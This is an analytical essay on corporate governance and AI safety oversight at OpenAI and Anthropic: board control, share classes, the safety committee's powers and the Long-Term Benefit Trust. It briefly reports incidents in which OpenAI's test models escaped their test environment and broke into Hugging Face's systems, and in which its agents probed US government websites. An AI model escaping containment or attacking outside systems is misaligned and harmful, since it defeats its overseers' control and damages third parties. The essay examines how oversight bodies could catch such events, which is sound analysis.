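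Many people blame the outcome on the directors' poor handling of the dismissal, and plenty of evidence supports them. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had taken Murati's information on trust and had not spoken to several of the people his memo named as witnesses, which he testified hadn't occurred to him. He had also not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. A full inquiry before the dismissal would have produced better evidence, but WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, and one that long would have been hard to hide from a chief executive who sat on the board and had an ally as its chair. The directors could perhaps have put Altman on leave while lawyers investigated.

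The board's explanations were weak partly because Murati had supplied much of the evidence and did not tell her team. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her support could decide the outcome. Murati was interim chief executive, and the weekend might have gone differently if she had publicly endorsed the dismissal.

But a better explanation cannot be the whole answer, because the two people at OpenAI who knew the case against Altman best, outside the three independent directors, both signed the letter demanding his return. Murati had heard the board's reasons in detail, and Sutskever had written them down. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) recounts that Sutskever later expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and voted to reinstate Altman. He had come to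 think that the company would not survive the dismissal, but he still testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to creating safe AGI.

Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury that she signed the employees' letter because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to Sarkari Forms. Each signature made OpenAI's collapse more likely, which gave others a reason to sign even if they distrusted Altman. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, since employees could move together and continue the same work. Employees also had money at stake, and critics later described the letter as an attempt to protect it. OpenAI's lawyers called that claim outrageous and unsupported. Campbell's testimony suggests that at least some signatories had other reasons, but it is not known how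 many.

Most likely, then, the structure worked as written, and the directors lost because the staff could leave. Poor preparation probably made the staff's reaction closer to unanimous than it had to be.

Most of the changes that followed were to the board. An outsider replaced one of Altman's executives as chair. The board grew, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July. None of these measures made it harder for staff to leave or for Microsoft to hire them.

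### A nonprofit with its own leaders and no control

In December 2024 the new board proposed that the company run itself and the nonprofit become a charity with its own leadership team. The plan would have separated commercial and mission leadership unusually clearly, and the nonprofit board, which had dismissed Altman, would have lost any say over the chief executive.

OpenAI's need for money explains much of the restructuring plan. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that many potential investors had recently declined to invest because the company could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on prompt changes to the structure. Investors would probably have asked for this even without the dismissal. The events of 2023 may have made them more insistent, and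 two of the directors most likely to object left the board as a result of those events.

Another reason OpenAI gave was that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business. The nonprofit had done little charitable work until then. A leadership team, a staff and a large holding of shares would have let it do a great deal. The table shows what it would have given up in return, using comparisons from Not For Private Gain and the terms OpenAI's lawyers described in May 2025.

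| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Its board governs the company directly | Votes of a minority shareholder | Sole power to appoint directors, and power to remove them at any time |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No, directors balance the two | No by default, directors balance the two |
| Profits above investors' caps | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | None, because the caps end |
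| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus the profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | A large holding, size not yet settled |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Reaches the business through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Reaches the business through the nonprofit's control |

The financial exchange is harder to judge than the loss of control. The nonprofit would have swapped a small stake and a right to everything above the caps for a much larger ordinary stake. If OpenAI became fairly successful, the nonprofit would probably do better under the plan. If OpenAI became successful beyond any precedent, the old right could have been worth far more, and the founders had designed the caps for that outcome. The existing terms also included a safeguard that kept investors from sharing in the financial benefits of AGI, which a conventional structure was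 expected to change, according to Fortune (2024).

Former employees were among the first to object. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned of "red flags" and worried that a separate, well-funded charity would give the business too much freedom to become a normal company, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported. He argued that the mission depended on product decisions, such as prices and safety measures, which the charity would not make. Other former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, arguing that nonprofit control had been crucial to OpenAI's strategy and recruitment.

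Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's directors would breach their legal duty to the public if they gave up control of how the company develops AGI, because the charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. More money for hospitals and schools would not make up for losing that control, it said, because funding them was not the charity's purpose. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general to step in.

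OpenAI based its defence on competition. In their May 2025 letter, its lawyers pointed out that Musk's own AI company had raised more than $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and that Google had committed $75 billion. They argued that if OpenAI could not raise money on similar terms, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission. This is a good argument for issuing ordinary shares, but it does not explain why the December plan also ended the nonprofit's power to choose the directors. OpenAI had already dropped that part of the plan by the time the lawyers wrote.

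### Why OpenAI reversed course

When OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, it gave no details of what the civic leaders and the two attorneys general had asked for. The attorneys general probably had the most influence. They supervise charities, so they could challenge a nonprofit that gave away its main power, and the December plan would have ended most of their oversight of the business. Employees' threat to resign, which had defeated the board in 2023, would not have worked on them, because a state government would still have other organizations to regulate.

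Ten days later the company's lawyers answered the April petition, telling California's attorney general that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. That was correct by then, but when the petitioners wrote, OpenAI had announced only the December plan, which would have left the nonprofit with a minority shareholder's votes. The lawyers added that the nonprofit would choose the company's directors and would have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission.

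The reversal did not bring back the 2019 arrangement. Altman told employees that capping profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many companies. The new company's directors would weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old company had put the mission first. Not For Private Gain replied that most of the safeguards it had listed were still missing. By the time the restructuring closed in October 2025, the attorneys general had restored the mission's priority for decisions about safety and security, but not for the rest of the business.

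## Who runs the business and who oversees the mission at OpenAI now?

The arrangement OpenAI completed in October 2025 rests largely on a memorandum of understanding between its nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly the same commitments in a separate statement, and in return neither office objected to the restructuring. The memorandum is short and fairly plain, but OpenAI has not published several of the documents behind it, so outsiders know more about what OpenAI promised than about how it keeps those promises.

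### Class N stock and the Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N common stock. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. Its board can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain describes that right as non-exclusive, so others, presumably the other shareholders, can remove directors too. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. Because the Foundation fills every seat, adding seats to the company's board would not weaken its control, as it would if the Foundation elected only a majority.

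As the holder of Class N shares, the Foundation must also give written consent before the company can change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or a material part of its assets, or issue more Class N shares. The company also needs consent to create most other kinds of stock with a vote on directors, or to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. This last right would probably let the Foundation block a bylaw change like the one that cost Ben & Jerry's independent directors their seats.

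These rights protect the company's structure. They do not cover prices, budgets, product launches, ordinary fundraising or the choice of chief executive. The old nonprofit board could dismiss Altman directly. The memorandum does not give the Foundation that power, so the Foundation would have to act through the directors it appoints.

Going public is not on the list either, and OpenAI filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, Inside Philanthropy reported. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive an IPO. The Class N powers should survive by default, because the company needs the Foundation's consent to reduce them. But the Foundation's board could give that consent, or give up the Class N shares, after notifying California's attorney general.

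The Foundation has more control over OpenAI than its financial stake suggests. At the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company, the Foundation held 26 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI. Yet Microsoft cannot appoint any directors. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

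The Foundation's warrant gives it more shares the further the share price ends up above the tenfold threshold. Judging by the value of the Foundation's stake, the company was worth $500 billion at the restructuring, so the Foundation would start to receive shares at a company value of about $5 trillion, or more if the company issues new shares in the meantime.

### When only the mission counts

OpenAI Group's directors ordinarily balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security issues, however, the company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee.

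The rule limits the arguments a director can use. If a three-month delay would cost $500 million in sales, a director cannot oppose it on the grounds that investors would lose money, but can still make the mission-based arguments that the money would have paid for safety research or that customers would move to a less careful competitor. A director who shares Altman's view that selling ChatGPT widely serves the mission can sincerely vote against the delay.

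The rule is still worth having because it protects a cautious director from shareholders who would otherwise complain about lost profit. It also makes a poor decision easier to criticise, because a director can no longer defend it by saying the board weighed every interest.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Skipping a safety test clearly counts, unlike changing the price of a subscription. Choosing a cheaper design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor is less clear, because a researcher may see it as a safety issue and a finance chief may see it as a cost issue. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish the contract that sets out the committee's rights, and doing so would probably settle some of the unclear cases.

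### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published procedure for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Normally, then, the person responsible for revenue also judges whether the product is safe to sell, and the Safety and Security Committee has to catch any mistakes.

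How easily the committee can do that depends on what happens if it says nothing. The memorandum provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests the company must wait for approval. But the memorandum also confirms the committee's authority to halt a release, which suggests that releases go ahead unless the committee objects.

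Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had asked for more data before its "final review" of models, so it seems to examine at least some models before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The company's determinations at these stages "may be reviewed with" the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" gives considerable discretion to whoever decides which models get a closer look.

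The committee oversees the company's safety and security processes in both "model development and deployment", so its members could ask about training and about models that only employees use, as well as about releases. Whether its approval right also covers training and internal models depends on the unpublished contract.

The framework is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. It therefore predated OpenAI's division into a foundation and a public benefit corporation, and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised in August to revise it.

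In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for violating it. But the framework mostly concerns models released to the public, and Not For Private Gain says it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold. The steps that restrain Altman's decision are therefore in the broader document, which has less legal force.

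The committee also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI only moved the same people into other groups, the committee's job is harder if it no longer knows whom to ask.

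### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September. That brought the Foundation to 11 directors, nine of whom vote on both boards.

| Foundation director | Background | Role on the company's board |
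|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs the AI start-up Sierra | Chair |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | Director |
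| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the financial firm BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Heads machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and US government adviser | Non-voting observer |

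Altman is now the only employee on OpenAI's board, so the outside directors can dismiss him without an insider's vote, which they needed in 2023. This is an improvement, although several of the outside directors have business ties to the company.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who has written about OpenAI's earlier structure, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires anyone on both boards to attend yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

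Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors without company seats, could decide a close dispute. Suppose both boards vote by simple majority and everyone votes. If five of the nine shared directors want to keep the chief executive and four want to dismiss him, he keeps his job by five votes to four on the company's board. On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano could join the four and win by six votes to five, and the Foundation could then replace some of the company's directors. Before Christiano arrived, the Foundation's vote would have been tied at five each. The two would still need four of the shared directors on their side, and if five agreed with them, the company's board could dismiss him without the Foundation.

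As a non-voting observer, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. The memorandum guarantees these rights to the committee's chair. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano is also a non-voting observer, but the memorandum does not guarantee him the same information. An observer should hear of a planned release when the company's directors do.

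### Christiano and paragraph 14

Paragraph 14 of the memorandum required "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline, but he may not meet the requirement. He was not a director in October 2025, and "current" could mean a person who held a seat when OpenAI signed. OpenAI's page on its structure supports that reading. It said a second Foundation director "will also transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which sounds like one of the seven shared directors leaving the company's board.

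"Current" could also mean anyone who is a Foundation director when the year ends, and Christiano easily fits that reading. Not For Private Gain describes the requirement without the word "current". *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the restructuring, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, but only barely.

Nine of 11 directors now serve on both boards, or 82 percent, down from 88 percent at the start. OpenAI reduced the overlap slightly by adding an outsider, while also adding two people to both boards. If one of the original directors had moved instead and nobody else had joined, six of eight would have served on both, or 75 percent.

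Christiano probably strengthens the Foundation's oversight more than a reassigned director would have. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is keeping his government post, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

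Christiano is also unlikely to flatter the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify from outside.

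Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo and Nakasone sit on the safety committee. D'Angelo and Nakasone also vote on the company's board. The full Foundation board presumably chooses the committee's members and could change its authority, provided it gives California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. So although the committee can overrule Altman on a release, the nine shared directors could in principle replace the committee.

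### Altman, Simo and Brockman

Altman has shared the commercial work with a series of executives. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, as chief executive of applications. Simo was to run the products and the business and report to Altman, who wanted more time for research, computing power and safety. This came fairly close to dividing business and mission between two executives, but Altman, who had the safety work, was also Simo's boss and still answered to investors for the whole company.

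Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since taken over much of the business. In May 2026 he took charge of the teams behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, according to remio, a software company's blog relaying a WIRED report. *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reported that by the summer he controlled all four arms of the company, while Altman concentrated on its overall direction and the planned IPO. Brockman was also the public face of the September launch of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In November, Jill Hazelbaker left the presidency of Uber to become OpenAI's chief corporate affairs officer. She reports to Brockman, not Altman (Constantin, 2026, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*).

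Brockman chaired the nonprofit's board until Altman's dismissal in 2023. He now has no seat on either board, which separates his management role from oversight more cleanly, though he and Altman both work on the commercial side. Having Brockman run products while Altman raises money frees some of Altman's time, but it doesn't require anyone to use that time to object to a release.

OpenAI once had an executive whose role was closer to overseeing the mission, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment. *OpenAI Report Card* lists the Mission Alignment team among four safety-focused teams that the company has dissolved over about two years. Such a team could not have stopped a release, but it could have raised questions before a decision reached Altman.

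### The Foundation's staff and its empty post

Taylor chairs both the board of the Foundation, which is responsible for the mission, and the board of the company it oversees. The Foundation has hired people mostly to give money away. Jacob Trefethen runs the life sciences programme and previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs AI resilience. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, helps charities and other civil society groups use AI. Robert Kaiden is the Foundation's chief financial officer, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, directs operations.

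Three of those five had worked at OpenAI. Business Today (2026) reported that Altman outlined the appointments when the Foundation announced them. A director can properly do that, but Altman was also introducing staff of the body meant to oversee him.

None of the five has a publicly described job overseeing the company. Zaremba's programme comes closest, because it funds independent testing of models and research on safety. By June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants across several fields. These grants may well produce evidence that embarrasses OpenAI, but they do not give the safety committee an analyst who can request a test result and read it within days.

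The Foundation does not appear to have announced an executive director, its most senior staff member. Taylor announced the search in March 2026, and the post was still vacant in September, when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's commitments. A charity with close to $200 billion in assets has reason to search carefully, but by December the search had lasted more than eight months.

Taylor's own description of the Foundation supports the critics. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and the Foundation was never supposed to run a laboratory. But Taylor chairs the Foundation, which controls the company, and he did not mention its oversight role. Under the memorandum, the company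 does not ensure safety by itself.

### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the oversight works comes from Kolter, who testified at the same trial. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, that its questions and requests for data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, found this encouraging. His account also fits the expectation that an overseer will use its milder powers most often.

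Kolter's testimony does not show which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. He spoke under oath, but as a director of an organisation that was defending itself in court. The company agreed each time, so nobody has seen what happens when a chief executive refuses.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. OpenAI's employees made the important decisions. According to Not For Private Gain's account, they linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that testing did not need to stop, and they resumed testing on 7 July after fixing a server that the models had crashed. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

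All of these were the kind of safety decisions the attorneys general cared about. But the mission-only rule binds directors and committee members, and the people who chose to continue testing were neither. The rule could have influenced them only through company policies that the committee had already examined and corrected. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

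The company then paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to deploy. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the most dangerous level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. "We have paused some frontier RL training," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

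In late September it halted training of its latest models again, soon after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed at the start of October. Both newspapers attribute the pauses to the company, but neither names who gave the order or mentions the committee, so Altman and his executives most likely decided.

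The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's executives will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, which is good news whoever ordered them. They are much weaker evidence that the mission body is effective. An executive who orders a pause can also end it, and by September OpenAI was under pressure from lawmakers, regulators and its own researchers. Kolter's committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, and effective oversight may leave few traces. But outsiders cannot tell whether the committee did so or learned of the pauses when everyone else did.

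In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had written to its board and safety committees urging the company to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor, according to a CNBC account relayed in Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle. The company may be telling the truth, but employees who doubt it may hesitate to bring their own concerns to the committee.

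An annual report could answer many of these questions. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish at least one a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026, and there is no clear sign of one since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so the company could say that the first report is not yet late. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain how the committee was told of safety incidents, when the committee used its authority and what staff it has. Even a full report would be limited by the fact that the company writes it, rather than the Foundation or the committee.

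### Whether the Foundation needs its own chief executive

Not For Private Gain has called for the nonprofit to have an independent chief executive with expertise in both philanthropy and overseeing the company. The committee's directors are part-time and have other careers, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff devoted to oversight. A full-time leader could hire engineers and lawyers, follow the company's work between meetings and speak for the mission when Taylor, who chairs both boards, might prefer a quiet compromise.

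OpenAI, however, shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance", which is a reasonable concern. A foundation chief executive with a large staff might start giving a separate opinion on every product, and customers could hear two versions of company policy, as Ben & Jerry's customers did. Giving more people access to unreleased models would also increase the risk of a leak.

OpenAI has already accepted divided authority on safety, though, because the committee can overrule the company on a release. An executive who worked for the committee would help it use that veto. So the objection applies fairly well to a rival head of products, but much less to someone who reads test results for Kolter.

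An independent chief executive would not be fully independent, because the Foundation's board would appoint and could dismiss them, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board. The chief executive would also have to be good at both funding Alzheimer's research and judging the risks of a new model, which may be part of why suitable candidates are scarce. It would probably be easier to hire an executive director for the grants and a separate head of oversight who reports to Kolter and whom only the committee can dismiss.

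Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research access and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Borrowed staff would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would do better with some employees of its own. Twenty specialists at an average of $1 million each would cost the Foundation $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the $1 billion it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants.

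## How is control divided at Anthropic?

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, shares no members with the company's board. Its trustees have careers elsewhere and no financial stake in Anthropic, and they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. Under the structure Anthropic adopted to go public in the autumn of 2026, its founders hold most of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.

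Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the fullest public account of how control is divided at the company. Anthropic filed this prospectus on 26 October and revised it before its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic has good reason to be accurate about who may vote on what. The prospectus also praises the founders' stewardship and the trustees' independence, but this is the company's own opinion.

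### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Two of the classes have only one share each. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes another class, for employees, that carries votes but no claim on profits.

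| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and generally nothing else | No |
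| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of whatever votes are at stake, not a fixed number, so Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without reducing the share's voting power.

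Anthropic's founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. That is roughly 10 percent of the company, given that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic has put into its own Public Benefit Fund are about 5 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Eldar and Ørberg might approve, since they worry more about overseers with a financial interest than about founders. But in September each founder still owned more than 240 million shares.

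Seven founders jointly control the founders' share. Each has one vote on how to use it, and any four can decide. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the support of three others, one of whom could be his sister Daniela, the company's president. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

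This part of the structure is much newer than the trust, which dates from 2023. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra voting power.

### Who can outvote whom

The trust began with little power over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's Class T stock, which carries the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In December 2023, the trust elected one of the five directors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, gave a qualified yes ("Kinda") when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

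The doubt comes from one of the seven board seats. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors outright, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

The board had the following members in May 2026, when Palazzolo listed them in an organisation chart for The Information.

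| Director | Background | Who chose the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Stockholders |
| Jay Kreps | Runs the software company Confluent | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, now lead independent director | The trust |
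| Vas Narasimhan | Runs the drug maker Novartis | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | Apparently the trust |

When Liddell joined, Anthropic said only that stockholders and the trust elect the board. If Anthropic's April claim is right, the trust has a fourth director, who is almost certainly Liddell because the two Amodeis and Razavi are very unlikely candidates. His seat may also be the one that depends on the committee's consent, though that could be any of the four.

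Suppose the board decides by simple majority, management plans to release a model, and a director proposes a three-month delay. If the trust's four directors agree, the delay passes by four votes to three. If one of the three directors whom the trust elects outright prefers the release, the delay fails by the same margin. The trustees can then replace that director, and the founders cannot stop them.

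Now suppose the director in the seventh seat is the one who prefers the release. The trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove that director, and founders who control the committee can refuse. The release then goes ahead even though all three directors whom the trust fully controls oppose it.

The seventh seat could also become vacant during a dispute. The trust could not fill it without the committee, and the founders could not fill it without a nominee from the trust. The board would then split three to three, and a tied proposal fails. A tie therefore helps whoever can act without the board. Executives could still release a model if they have the authority to do so alone, but a tie would block the release if it required board approval.

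A proposal to dismiss the chief executive would also fail in a tie. Even if Dario Amodei did not vote, the trust's three directors could not pass it alone, because the two other directors elected by stockholders and the seventh director could match their votes.

The founders also need one vote from the other side to win a dispute, because they can choose three directors but cannot remove the trust's. Their advantage is that most disputes will probably concern something management already wants to do. It seems fairer to say that the trust and the founders control three seats each and share the seventh than that the trust controls the board.

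If Anthropic has kept its early 2026 rule that certain decisions require approval from 61 percent of directors, the trust's four directors could not pass those decisions by themselves.

### The "controlled company" exemption

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and that Anthropic is using this status to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend board candidates, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

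Oddly, because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic may seat an executive on the committee that can reject the trust's choice for the seventh seat. Independent directors could consult the founders, who have useful knowledge of which directors the company needs, without giving them a veto.

Daniela Amodei's position is unusually strong. She runs much of the company as president, chairs the board that supervises management, sits on the committee that vets directors and has one of the seven votes on the founders' share. At OpenAI, an outsider chairs both boards, although he has drawn criticism for holding both posts.

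Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust seems to have chosen both. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but nobody has reported that Anthropic's can.

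### The chief executive and the release decision

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. A spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even after its powers had fully phased in. The prospectus describes the same limit, so the trustees would have to rely on the directors to remove Amodei.

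Amodei leads the business and also claims responsibility for the mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter when he worked there, which gives him some standing to make the claim.

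The founders may be well equipped to look after the mission, but they also own a great deal of stock, which gives them a conflicting interest. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so it evidently expects its mission and its commercial interests to conflict sometimes. It also describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", which resembles Altman's view that OpenAI's products serve its mission. If that were always so, Anthropic would have little need for a trust.

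The prospectus is unclear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic excludes the trust from the decision, stating that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

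Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the trust. This suggests that the trustees might learn of a release in time to object but could not stop it.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider money. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* compares OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues with the ordinary duty of Anthropic's board to balance financial and other interests. An Anthropic director could apparently vote against a safety delay because it would cost $500 million in sales, provided the director had also considered the danger. But Anthropic warns shareholders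 that the board may not resolve such conflicts in their favour.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

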